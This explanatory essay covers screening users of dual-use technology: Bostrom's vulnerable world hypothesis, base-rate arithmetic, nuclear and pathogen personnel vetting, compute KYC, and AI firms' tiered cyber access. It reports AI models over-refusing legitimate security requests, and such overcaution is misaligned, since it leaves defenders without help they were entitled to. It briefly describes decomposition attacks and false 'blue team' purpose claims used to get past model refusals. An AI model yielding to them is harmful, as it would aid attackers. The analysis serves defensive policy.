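# Safe access to transformative technology: screening users, containing and monitoring use, and building defences

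## The problem of many users and a few who would do harm

A *transformative technology* is one powerful enough to change society greatly. Some of these technologies are useful to many people but could also let one person or a small group cause a catastrophe. Making them widely available is risky because the few people who would do harm could get them too. Nuclear fission and DNA synthesis are older examples, and since early 2026 AI companies have restricted access to some of their most capable models for similar reasons.

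Dual-use technology can serve both protective and harmful ends, often through the same steps. The problem arises even with ordinary requests to an AI model. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", where a vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended. A maintainer would use the list of flaws to repair them, but an attacker with a copy of somebody else's program would use it to break in, and has no reason to word the request differently.

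Three months later, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how the model answered the same request, word for word, from two different accounts. The request was for working attack code against a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. The model declined when an ordinary user asked, but wrote the code and instructions for a security worker whom OpenAI had approved.

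Closer reading of a request helps up to a point. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) divides work on a software flaw into three stages. Analysis explains what is wrong. In one example, poor error handling in a function of the programming language PHP lets data spill outside the memory reserved for it. A proof of concept is a minimal input that shows the flaw is real, such as one that makes PHP crash. An exploit uses the flaw for some purpose, such as controlling a server remotely. The paper treats analysis as safe and exploits as risky. Proofs of concept can be either, since a defender needs one to check a repair and an attacker can build on it. When the researchers gave an AI model the proofs of concept that experts had rated closest to a weapon, it produced a working exploit in 26 of 27 cases, against 15 of 27 without them. The rating was also difficult, and pairs of experts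 disagreed about what was safe and what was risky in roughly one comparison out of six.

Refusing every doubtful request also hinders legitimate users. Saebo and colleagues tested seven closed models, and the five that refused every risky request also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. In July 2026, when AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, leading models would not help its defenders with critical parts of the response. So the defenders switched to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

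Providers also cannot screen requests simply by asking users their purpose. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) rejects stated purpose as a sufficient basis for decisions, because malicious users can disguise theirs. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the requests that declared a legitimate purpose and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed the declarations from the first set, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models are old and the exact rates are out of date, but an attacker can still easily type a sentence like "I'm on the blue team".

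### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Someone who misuses a single software flaw usually does limited damage. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if the damage had no such limit. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

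His main illustration is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very difficult to produce. In the alternative history, a battery, a piece of metal and some glass are enough, and the physicist Leo Szilard realises this in 1933. Szilard could try to persuade colleagues to stop publishing, but he would have to explain why, which would spread the secret. A government could ban nuclear physics, but displaced students would wonder about the reason, some would work it out, and scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. Confiscating the ingredients would fail because they are everywhere. Sooner or later, extortionists, nihilists and people curious to see what happens would start destroying cities.

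The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has by then moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

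- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns.
- No dependable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, above all where national security is at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many actors pursue their own interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. These few are the *apocalyptic residual*.

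Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by how the devastation comes about. "Easy nukes" is a Type-1 case because the means are so widely available that the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would cause mass destruction, gets hold of them. In Type-2a, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating, as two nuclear states would if whichever struck first could escape retaliation. In Type-2b, a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up, as in a much worse version of global warming. In Type-0, a technology has a hidden danger and causes devastation by accident, and even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead with it. Identifying users with destructive motives addresses Type-1 most directly. It does little about the other types, because the people who cause the damage may have normal motives.

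The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still count as a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom imagines a small nuclear bomb that five semi-skilled people could build in a year, and thinks most cities might survive that. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions from one release, civilisation would probably not last long.

This is a thought experiment, and Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and he doesn't choose between the two. He warns against trusting intuition, citing Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, yet was sure that the atomic bomb would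 never go off. The anecdote weakens the case for dismissing the hypothesis on intuition, but it is not evidence that a black ball exists.

### The arithmetic of scale

Bostrom's case for the apocalyptic residual relies on the law of large numbers. Suppose N people can use a technology and a fraction p of them would use it to cause a catastrophe. This fraction is a *base rate*, the share of a population that has some trait before anyone tests for it. The expected number of harmful users is Np. Each user has a 1−p chance of being harmless, so if users are independent, the chance that all of them are harmless is (1−p)^N, and the chance of at least one harmful user is 1−(1−p)^N.

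With a million users and p at one in 100,000, the expected number is ten, and the chance of at least one is about 99.995%. The same p gives very different results for smaller groups:

| Users (N) | Expected harmful users (Np) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

For small p, the chance of at least one harmful user is very close to 1−e^(−Np), so it depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of harmful users. Halving p in the bottom row still leaves five expected harmful users and a 99.3% chance of at least one. To reduce that chance to 1% among a million users, p would have to fall to about one in 100 million.

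Which column matters more depends on the technology. If a single success would be catastrophic, as with Bostrom's pathogen, the chance of at least one success matters more. With easy nukes, a single attacker could destroy a city, but it would take hundreds to devastate civilisation, so the expected number is more important.

The formula also assumes that users are harmful independently of one another, but real plotters often come in groups. If the harmful users in the bottom row, ten on average, always came in groups of ten, the expected number of groups would be one and the chance of at least one group would be 63%. Clustering makes an attack less likely for a given expected number of harmful users, although a group can presumably do more than its members could alone.

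Even a small yearly risk adds up over time. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), Sotos supposes that E people or organisations each have a means of ending civilisation, and that each has a probability P of setting it off in any given year. The chance of surviving y years is (1−P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is roughly 0.7/(EP) years. To estimate how many people might one day be able to exploit a dangerous genetic technique, Sotos counted the people who had written five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. With E at 180,000 and P at one in a million, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates a median survival time of 3.8 years.

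That number does not yet describe the real world. Sotos counts in E only those who could both make the weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale. For nuclear weapons he puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though bomb designs are comparatively well known. Someone who can publish on genetics is still far from being able to do both. His P, however, covers folly and ineptitude as well as malice, so it can be larger than the share of people who mean harm.

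### How many would want to, and how many could

The obvious objection is that hardly anyone wants mass destruction, and fewer still are competent to cause it. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) make this case in *Existential Terrorism*. They accept that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people will want to exterminate humanity. But an individual would find this much harder than a group would, and a group's members generally have to share an ideology that endorses the aim. Few such ideologies exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had one, and it sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed thirteen people. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term.

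The objection concerns p, not N. The value of p is the share of users who would want to cause a catastrophe multiplied by the share of those who could carry it out with the technology. If one user in 100,000 wants to cause a catastrophe, and one in a hundred of those is competent enough to succeed, p drops to one in ten million. Among a million users, the expected number of harmful ones is then 0.1, and the chance of at least one falls from near certainty to 9.5%.

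So competence can matter a great deal, but it is also the part of p most likely to change with a new technology. Kallenborn and Ackerman themselves describe a "deskilling" of biology, in which students at an annual competition do work that a few years earlier required experienced staff in advanced laboratories. In software, Saebo and colleagues relay a report from the AI company Anthropic that engineers with no security background obtained working exploits overnight with one of its models. A working exploit is very far from a weapon of mass destruction, but past failures by would-be attackers are weaker evidence about a technology that supplies the skill they lacked. Kallenborn and Ackerman are also assessing the risk of extinction or global collapse, and more people could cause a smaller catastrophe.

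The share of people who want to do harm is also uncertain. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no threat of punishment would deter, but this is his judgement rather than a measurement. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to treating the residual as a fixed group. He argues that experience radicalises some of its members, and that totalitarian rule is an important cause. His central example is a fictional astrophysicist whom the Cultural Revolution turns against humanity, so the claim is better read as a hypothesis than as a finding. If he is right, heavy-handed surveillance could increase the number of people it is meant to detect.

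### Person, use and world

A catastrophe of this kind requires a person who would cause it, a use of the technology that achieves it, and a world vulnerable to that use. Proposals for safe access address one or more of these conditions.

*User screening* means deciding who may use the technology, before granting access, based on evidence about the individual or organisation. It aims to lower p among those admitted, and usually lowers N as well. The evidence may be limited to a customer's identity and declared purpose, as in *know-your-customer (KYC) checks*, which originated in banking. It may also be more extensive, as in the background checks that Bostrom suggests for staff in some biological laboratories. Under *vetted access*, approved users get capabilities, or looser safeguards, that others do not. Any such test will turn away some harmless people and pass some harmful ones.

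*Containment* and *monitoring* apply to how a technology is used, whoever the user is. Containment means setting technical and physical limits on what a technology can do or reach, such as by sealing a laboratory or training an AI model to refuse certain requests. Monitoring means observing use to detect, stop and trace misuse. AI companies do much of their monitoring with *classifiers*, automated systems that label requests or outputs, for example as harmful, so that the company can block or review them. Bostrom combines containment and monitoring in his proposal that a small number of closely watched firms make DNA to order, instead of anyone who wants a synthesis machine having one. Preventive policing of whole populations is an extreme form of the same approach.

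*Defensive measures*, such as software patches and vaccines, change the world so that misuse does less harm. Sotos counts better defences as a reduction in E because fewer people can then do serious damage, even if just as many have bad intentions. Nielsen similarly points out that whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems of the people exposed to it.

The alternative to screening users, containing and monitoring use, and building defences is to refuse to build the technology. Bostrom thinks this would be unrealistic and ruinous as a general policy but sensible for a few especially dangerous lines of research.

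In practice, developers combine these measures. In its February 2026 announcement, OpenAI described identity checks for users who wanted to do high-risk security work, a model trained to refuse clearly malicious requests, and classifiers that watched for suspicious activity. It also promised $10 million in credits for defensive work by teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

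## The case for admitting only trustworthy users

The main argument for screening users is that facts about the sender can indicate the purpose of a request when its content does not. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone asking an AI model which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine researcher and someone trying to alter the virus to evade antibodies would need this information.

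A model that judges requests only by their text will sometimes help an attacker, and Wybitul thinks attackers can easily exploit this. If a model refuses to explain how to make a virus evade the immune system, an attacker can use a *decomposition attack*, splitting the task into ordinary questions that a student might ask. Training the model to resist trickery doesn't help much, because no single question contains a trick. An identity document or a biosafety certificate is harder to fake than a stated purpose because someone else issues it.

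### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 accounts ask an AI model for working code to exploit a newly published flaw in software that hospitals use to store scans. (The numbers are invented.) 1,000 of them mean harm, and the other 9,000 want to test or repair their own systems. They all word the request the same way, so after reading it the provider still puts the chance that a given sender means harm at 10%.

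The provider now checks who is asking. Suppose 20% of the harmless senders can prove they belong to a hospital security team, and only one harmful sender in 1,000 can pass as a member, perhaps by using a stolen account.

| Sender | Harmless | Harmful | Chance that the sender means harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified hospital team | 1,800 | 1 | 0.06% |
| Anonymous account | 7,200 | 999 | 12.2% |

Bayes' theorem gives the same result without counting senders. Before the check, the odds that a sender is harmful are 1 to 9. Harmful senders pass at a rate of 0.001 and harmless ones at a rate of 0.2, so passing multiplies the odds by 0.001/0.2, or 1/200, which brings them to 1 to 1,800.

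Whether to answer depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Let B be the benefit of helping a harmless sender, C the damage from helping a harmful one, and q the chance that the sender means harm. Answering does more good than harm if (1−q)B is greater than qC, or equivalently, if C/B is less than (1−q)/q. That limit is about 7 for the anonymous accounts and 1,800 for the hospital teams. If C is 100 times B, the provider should refuse the anonymous accounts and answer the hospital teams, even though their requests are identical.

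The result depends heavily on how many harmful senders pass. If 2% of them could pose as hospital staff, 20 attackers would be approved alongside the 1,800 defenders, the limit would fall to 90, and the provider should refuse the hospital teams too. The result also depends on what the technology can do. For a pathogen that could start a pandemic, C might be millions of times B, and one attacker among 1,801 approved users would be far too many. The rule also turns away 7,200 harmless people, four-fifths of those with a good reason to ask.

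### Tying knowledge to credentials

Wybitul proposes that providers refuse doubtful requests by default and let users unlock particular kinds of knowledge. Experts would first sort sensitive material into categories and decide what proof each requires. In his biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certification. As the model writes an answer, a classifier checks whether it falls into a restricted category. If the user lacks the required credential, the system refuses and names the missing credential. When the classifier is unsure, the system can keep fuller records and hold the answer for a safety review.

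Wybitul calls this a strict improvement for requests that a model already refuses. Legitimate users can accept the refusal, as they do now, or prove who they are and get an answer. He is right about their convenience, but less clearly right about safety. If the model previously refused everyone, no attacker got the answer, whereas now an attacker who passes the check does. He replies that providers can make the check strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. That may be good enough when the risk is attack code, but not when it is a pandemic.

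New checks are harder to justify for requests that models already answer, because they make access worse for legitimate users. Wybitul thinks they are still worthwhile in pathogen biology, where Götting and colleagues found that leading models had more tacit knowledge than 94% of expert virologists. He estimates that even a deliberately crude system, which requires verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85% of queries. For comparison, he cites an existing set of safety classifiers that wrongly refuse about 0.5%. But the 0.85% is an average over all users, and a microbiologist would face the check constantly.

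Other proposals for biology would limit what even approved users can access. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, recommends opening one class of restricted content to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them. It also recommends that developers remove a more dangerous class from the training data, and that models refuse requests for it from everyone except researchers checking that the removal worked. Content about the most dangerous pathogens would stay restricted even for verified scientists. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends tying access to a verified purpose as well as a verified user. It adds that no single safeguard is enough, because people can circumvent access controls and human review can become cursory.

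*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (July 2024) described schemes for admitting only trustworthy users as hypothetical. AI companies have since built them for cybersecurity. In biology, according to *BioTIER*, nobody had systematically verified AI models' users by institutional affiliation as of July 2026, although other fields have the infrastructure to do so.

### Identity, role, reliability and benevolence

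"Trustworthy" can mean several things. A screen may try to establish a person's *identity*, *reliability* and *benevolence*, and whether they have a legitimate *role*. Evidence for one of these may be weak evidence for another.

Identity is the easiest thing to verify. A person shows a government document, and a company supplies proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of its directors and owners. The provider can check much of this against official registers. Wybitul puts the one-off cost of commercial identity checks at under $2 per user. The provider then knows who to look for if something goes wrong, but not whether a user intends harm, since a first-time attacker can have a valid passport.

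A person has a legitimate role if their work requires the technology. An employer, a professional certificate or a signed agreement about a particular project can confirm this. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes secure computing environments for the most hazardous biological data. Data custodians would approve both the researcher and the institution, and bind them by contract to projects in the public interest. Such evidence shows what someone's job is, but not that every request they make is part of it.

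Reliability means handling access competently and following the rules, for example by protecting a password, staying sober at work and reporting mistakes. Training records and medical histories help in judging it, but much of the evidence comes from supervisors who see the person regularly. This makes reliability expensive to check, and hard to check remotely.

No credential proves that a person has good intentions, so screeners mostly look for signs of bad ones, such as violent convictions, threats or membership of a terrorist group. They may also interview the applicant and people who know them. If screeners find nothing worrying, the applicant may be harmless, may have hidden harmful intentions well, or may not have formed them yet.

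Good intentions and reliability do not always go together, even in one workplace. A hospital security engineer who leaves her laptop unlocked on a train may be well-meaning but unreliable. A colleague who plans to sell patient records may be punctual, sober and careful, and these habits make him harder to catch. In the worked example, the provider confirmed only identity and role, without examining motives. The chance of harm still fell from 10% to 0.06%, because few attackers have jobs on hospital security teams.

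A user's role can serve as a proxy for benevolence, which is the best reason to think that screening can be useful even if benevolence itself is impossible to measure. The proxy only has to be much more common among harmless users than among harmful ones. The weakness is that once a hospital job grants access, attackers have a reason to steal a hospital employee's account or apply for the job.

Identifying users also helps after the provider grants them access. Wybitul expects basic identity checks to be useful mainly because they leave a trail for investigators, and people who know about the trail may decide against misuse. Bans become harder to evade, because ten passports are much harder to obtain than ten email accounts. A provider that knows which accounts belong to the same person can also spot a decomposition attack spread across them.

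Deterrence should work best on people who want to enjoy the proceeds of a crime, and hardly at all on Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Users also lose some privacy, because the provider has a record of what named people asked. Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and logging tools that protect users' privacy.

### Nuclear weapons staff

The US military has long screened for reliability as well as identity and role. Its Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) covers people whose duties involve nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense sets out the current rules in its manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended 2022). In an older directive, the department described the aim as "the highest possible standards of individual reliability".

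A nominee has normally been through a background investigation for a security clearance. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025), a certifying official then reviews that investigation and the nominee's personnel and health records, checks that the nominee is qualified for the position, and interviews them. The official looks for qualities such as dependability, mental alertness, emotional stability and a positive attitude towards nuclear duty. Everyone selected is subject to drug testing, and people in designated nuclear command-and-control positions are also subject to random polygraph tests to detect espionage.

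After certification, the certifying official and others must observe the person's behaviour frequently and consistently. According to Colón-Francia and Fortner (2014), in *AF improves its personnel reliability program*, the official is normally the person's own commander, and the standards apply off duty as well as on. The Department of Defense (2006) regulation that preceded the current manual had separate procedures for suspending, decertifying and reinstating people, so a commander could act on a doubt before proving that anything was wrong.

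Removals used to be common. In the late 1970s the programme covered well over 100,000 people, and the military decertified roughly 5,000 of them a year, or about 4%, according to figures that the Stanford physician Herbert Abrams analysed. Many of the cases involved drug or alcohol abuse and few had anything to do with sabotage, so the figures are weak evidence of how many malicious people the programme stopped. But they show that thousands of people who had passed the initial checks later fell below the standard, or turned out never to have met it.

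A one-time screen would have missed the people who changed. But continuing evaluation relies on conditions that most technology providers can't reproduce. A commander sees the same staff every week and can take someone off duty the same day, while an AI company with a million customers sees only text from their accounts. The company could watch how an account is used, but that is monitoring use rather than screening users, and it would learn little about whether the user has started drinking.

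### People who handle dangerous pathogens

US law requires people to pass a *security risk assessment* before they can have access to *select agents*, a group of dangerous pathogens and toxins that includes those that cause anthrax, plague and Ebola.

The laboratory must first register with the Federal Select Agent Program and name each person who needs access. That person then submits personal details and fingerprints to the FBI, which searches criminal, immigration and terrorism databases. The law disqualifies several groups, including fugitives, people convicted of crimes punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful users of controlled drugs, people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, and most foreign nationals from countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism. The authorities can also refuse people whom they reasonably suspect of involvement in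 terrorism. Approval lasts for at most three years, after which the person must repeat the check.

This is closer to a checklist than to a nuclear commander's judgement. Clerks can apply it consistently to thousands of people, and an applicant can dispute a mistaken record. But the FBI looks for documented facts, so somebody with no record will pass whatever they intend. Several of the disqualifying facts, such as nationality, are also weak evidence of whether a scientist would release a pathogen.

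Since 2012, laboratories handling the most dangerous select agents, known as Tier 1, have also had to assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards, with procedures for colleagues to report concerns. The government introduced these rules after the FBI concluded that an Army scientist with authorised access had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. The rules made the system for pathogens more like the one for nuclear weapons, because local supervisors now add evidence that no database contains.

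### From bank customers to computing customers

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks in banking cover far more people and require much less information about them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes the duties of US financial institutions. A bank establishes who the customer is and, for a company, who ultimately owns or controls it. It assesses each customer's risk and investigates riskier customers more closely. It then monitors accounts and reports suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury.

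The early history is not encouraging. Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 sharply increased reporting, but customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people divided their money into smaller amounts across several days or accounts. This is called *structuring*, and Congress eventually made it a crime in itself. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. These figures don't measure how much crime the checks prevented.

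Egan and Heim want the US government to require similar checks from companies that rent out *compute*, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. The checks would apply to customers who use about as much compute as it took to train the leading models of 2023. The provider would collect company records and the identities of key staff and owners, verify them against government registers, and ask what the customer broadly plans to do. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile, such as those with unclear funding. Only a handful of developers would have crossed the threshold at the time, so the burden would have been far smaller than in banking.

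Renting out chips gives a company more control than selling them, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, while an exporter can't take back a chip it has sold. The provider also already knows how many chips the customer uses and for how long, because it bills for them on that basis.

A customer's purpose is much harder to check than their identity. Some cloud services encrypt customers' work so that the provider cannot see it, and training a new model can resemble running an existing one. Egan and Heim suggest looking at which chips a customer orders, how they are networked and how long they run, since these tend to differ with the purpose. A customer could still evade this check by splitting a large project among several providers. The providers would need to share information to detect the split, and antitrust law may restrict such sharing. The scheme would also miss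 smaller specialised models, some of which already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons.

The US government proposed a version of this in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The law firm Blank Rome compared the required customer identity records to those that banks keep. In a March 2025 copy of AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as not yet enacted.

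In November 2026 the bureau issued a different rule, aimed mainly at China's use of American chips in other countries. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. The bureau expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's KYC checks, including whether interests in the listed countries own or control its customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a data centre's refusal to provide enough information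 counts as a warning sign.

These checks establish who a customer is and the nationality of its owners. They may be sensible if the aim is to slow a rival state's AI development, but they are a poor test of whether a particular user is dangerous. A malicious group in an unlisted country could pass, while a supplier could need a licence to serve a large Chinese hospital network that wanted the same chips for cancer research.

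### Making people good

Every scheme described so far takes people's motives as they are and tries to admit the right people. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have proposed changing the motives. Their 2008 article, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity*, argues that it is generally easier to do great harm than great good. Almost any driver could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but very few will ever get the chance to save that many.

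Scientific progress widens the gap because it increases the harm that one person can do. Persson and Savulescu worry that drugs or genetic changes that made people cleverer would speed this up. Eventually a small group might be able to cause "ultimate harm", making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Even a tiny minority with bad motives would then be too many, so humanity's moral character would have to improve along with its knowledge.

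Persson and Savulescu support moral education but doubt it will be enough, so they propose *moral enhancement* by biomedical means. They argue that altruism and the sense of fairness are partly biological, citing research in which identical twins responded more similarly than fraternal twins to unfair offers in a bargaining game. If biology influences these traits, drugs or genetic methods might be able to strengthen them. They suggest that a safe treatment should probably be compulsory, since the people who most need it would be the least likely to volunteer.

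Persson and Savulescu's 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*, extends the argument to ordinary people. Human moral psychology evolved when people lived in small groups and had only simple tools. People therefore care most about those close to them and about the near future, respond weakly to large numbers of victims, and feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent. Persson and Savulescu think these dispositions help explain both the slow response to climate change and the danger from weapons of mass destruction. They don't claim to have a treatment, and say the research is at an early stage.

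John Harris, a philosopher who supports many other kinds of human enhancement, objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He takes from Milton's *Paradise Lost* the idea that humans were made able to stand but free to fall. Harris argues that there would be no virtue in doing right if people could not choose to do wrong. He also doubts that a treatment could remove only bad emotions, because strong aversions are sometimes appropriate and useful. He would rather improve people's reasoning, through education and perhaps cognitive enhancement, and let them work out what they ought to do.

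Persson and Savulescu reply that kind people are no less free than cruel ones. Someone who would never consider torturing a child still acts for reasons, and a treatment that made others more like that person would leave them able to do so too. This is a good answer if the treatment changes what people are inclined to do, but not if it makes wrongdoing impossible. They discuss that second case using an imaginary "God Machine", which detects when someone is about to form a gravely immoral intention and changes their mind. They accept that the machine takes away some freedom, but argue that preventing the worst crimes could justify the loss.

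Moral enhancement mild enough to satisfy Harris would leave some people free to cause a catastrophe with dangerous technology, and a few of them might. Stopping them would require a stronger treatment, and it would have to reach everybody, including people in hiding and in countries that refused to take part.

Bostrom objects that if a technology allows one person to devastate civilisation, shrinking the apocalyptic residual does nothing unless it falls to zero. Other technologies might require hundreds or thousands of attackers, but nobody knows in advance which kind will appear. He therefore treats each order of magnitude for the number of attackers required as about equally likely, and estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%.

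A simple calculation gives a figure like that. One person in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose the number of attackers needed is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, and so on. The chance that 8,000 people are enough is then proportional to the logarithm of 8,000, which is 3.9 in base ten. Halving the group to 4,000 lowers the logarithm to 3.6, which reduces the risk by about 8%. To halve the risk, moral enhancement would have to reduce the group from 8,000 to about 90, which means changing nearly 99% of them.

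Bostrom is more hopeful about cases where only a few actors have the dangerous capability. If the danger comes from two nuclear powers, making even one of them more peaceful could help a great deal. Similarly, a new biological technique might be usable only by specialists in a certain type of laboratory for its first few years. Screening applicants for those jobs more closely could then meaningfully reduce the risk, and allow time to prepare other protections before the technique became easy enough for everyone else to use.

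## How AI companies vet users for their most capable models

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each began giving approved security workers AI capabilities that they withhold from other customers. Both companies sort users into a few tiers, a cruder method than Wybitul's plan to tie each kind of knowledge to its own credential. A tier loosens the safeguards for a broad kind of work, such as analysing malware or breaking into a system with its owner's permission.

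A refusal can come from the model's own training or from the classifiers around it. A company can therefore relax the classifiers for an approved customer and leave the model unchanged, or offer a separate model trained to refuse less. OpenAI does both. Anthropic mainly relaxes the classifiers, and also gives approved customers Claude Mythos, its most capable family of models for cybersecurity.

### OpenAI: from identity checks to specialised models

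OpenAI's programme started in February 2026 as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. Its models refused fewer requests from individuals who passed an automated identity check, and a few organisations were invited to use more permissive models. Approved users were still not allowed to create malware, steal data or test other people's systems without permission. OpenAI expected many other models, including open-weight ones, to have similar abilities soon, and wanted defenders to have those abilities first.

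OpenAI expanded the programme in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Users who gave further proof that they worked in cyber defence could ask for GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version of its general model with fewer restrictions. The model could, for example, examine a compiled program for malware without the source code. OpenAI said it would rely on objective criteria such as know-your-customer (KYC) checks and automate them over time, because it didn't think it should decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves".

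Later that month, OpenAI opened the programme to vetted government bodies, from federal agencies to local offices. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, contrasted this with Anthropic's much smaller group of partners. OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, told Gold that advanced defensive tools shouldn't go only to the biggest and richest companies.

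By May there were three levels of access, and OpenAI illustrated them by extending its React example. An approved user who already had the attack code asked to try it on a live website. The general model with Trusted Access declined and offered to help check the user's own systems. The more specialised GPT‑5.5‑Cyber prepared the attack and tried it on a local test service. The request contained no evidence that the user was allowed to attack the website, so OpenAI was relying on what it already knew about the customer and on the customer's promise to stay within the rules.

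OpenAI said at the time that it had trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to be more permissive, not to be much more capable. Its later cyber models are also more capable. In OpenAI's own tests on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, GPT‑6 Cyber scored 48.5% and its predecessor 32.1%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). GPT‑6 Cyber also beat the general model it was built from on most cyber tasks, even those where the general model did not refuse. An attacker who gets through OpenAI's screening therefore now gets a model that is more capable as well as less likely to refuse.

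### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

In August OpenAI introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work, such as reviewing code, studying malware and responding to break-ins. It gave users GPT‑5.6 Sol, then a leading general model, without the surrounding classifiers. Daybreak Red is for more advanced research and authorised attacks, and came with a specialised model called GPT‑5.6‑Cyber.

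OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its classifiers on and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT‑5.6‑Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the classifiers made almost no difference because the model itself was trained to refuse these requests. The check between the Blue and Red tiers therefore matters most for such work.

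OpenAI released GPT‑6 Cyber in November and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework for dangerous capabilities. At first, only selected Daybreak Red customers with a separate approval could use it. OpenAI also requires them to list the network addresses they will send requests from, so a stolen password or key won't work from an attacker's own network.

OpenAI has restricted who can get the strongest capabilities and what the lower tier includes. In August it described both tiers, Blue and Red, as available to approved individuals and organisations. By the end of November individuals could apply only for Blue, the lower tier, although a few had Red as an exception. Blue also no longer loosened the safeguards on the newest general models, GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol. Customers needed Red for that. These restrictions are a reasonable response to more capable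 models, but a defender whose approval stays the same can still fall behind as new models are released.

### Protecting approved accounts

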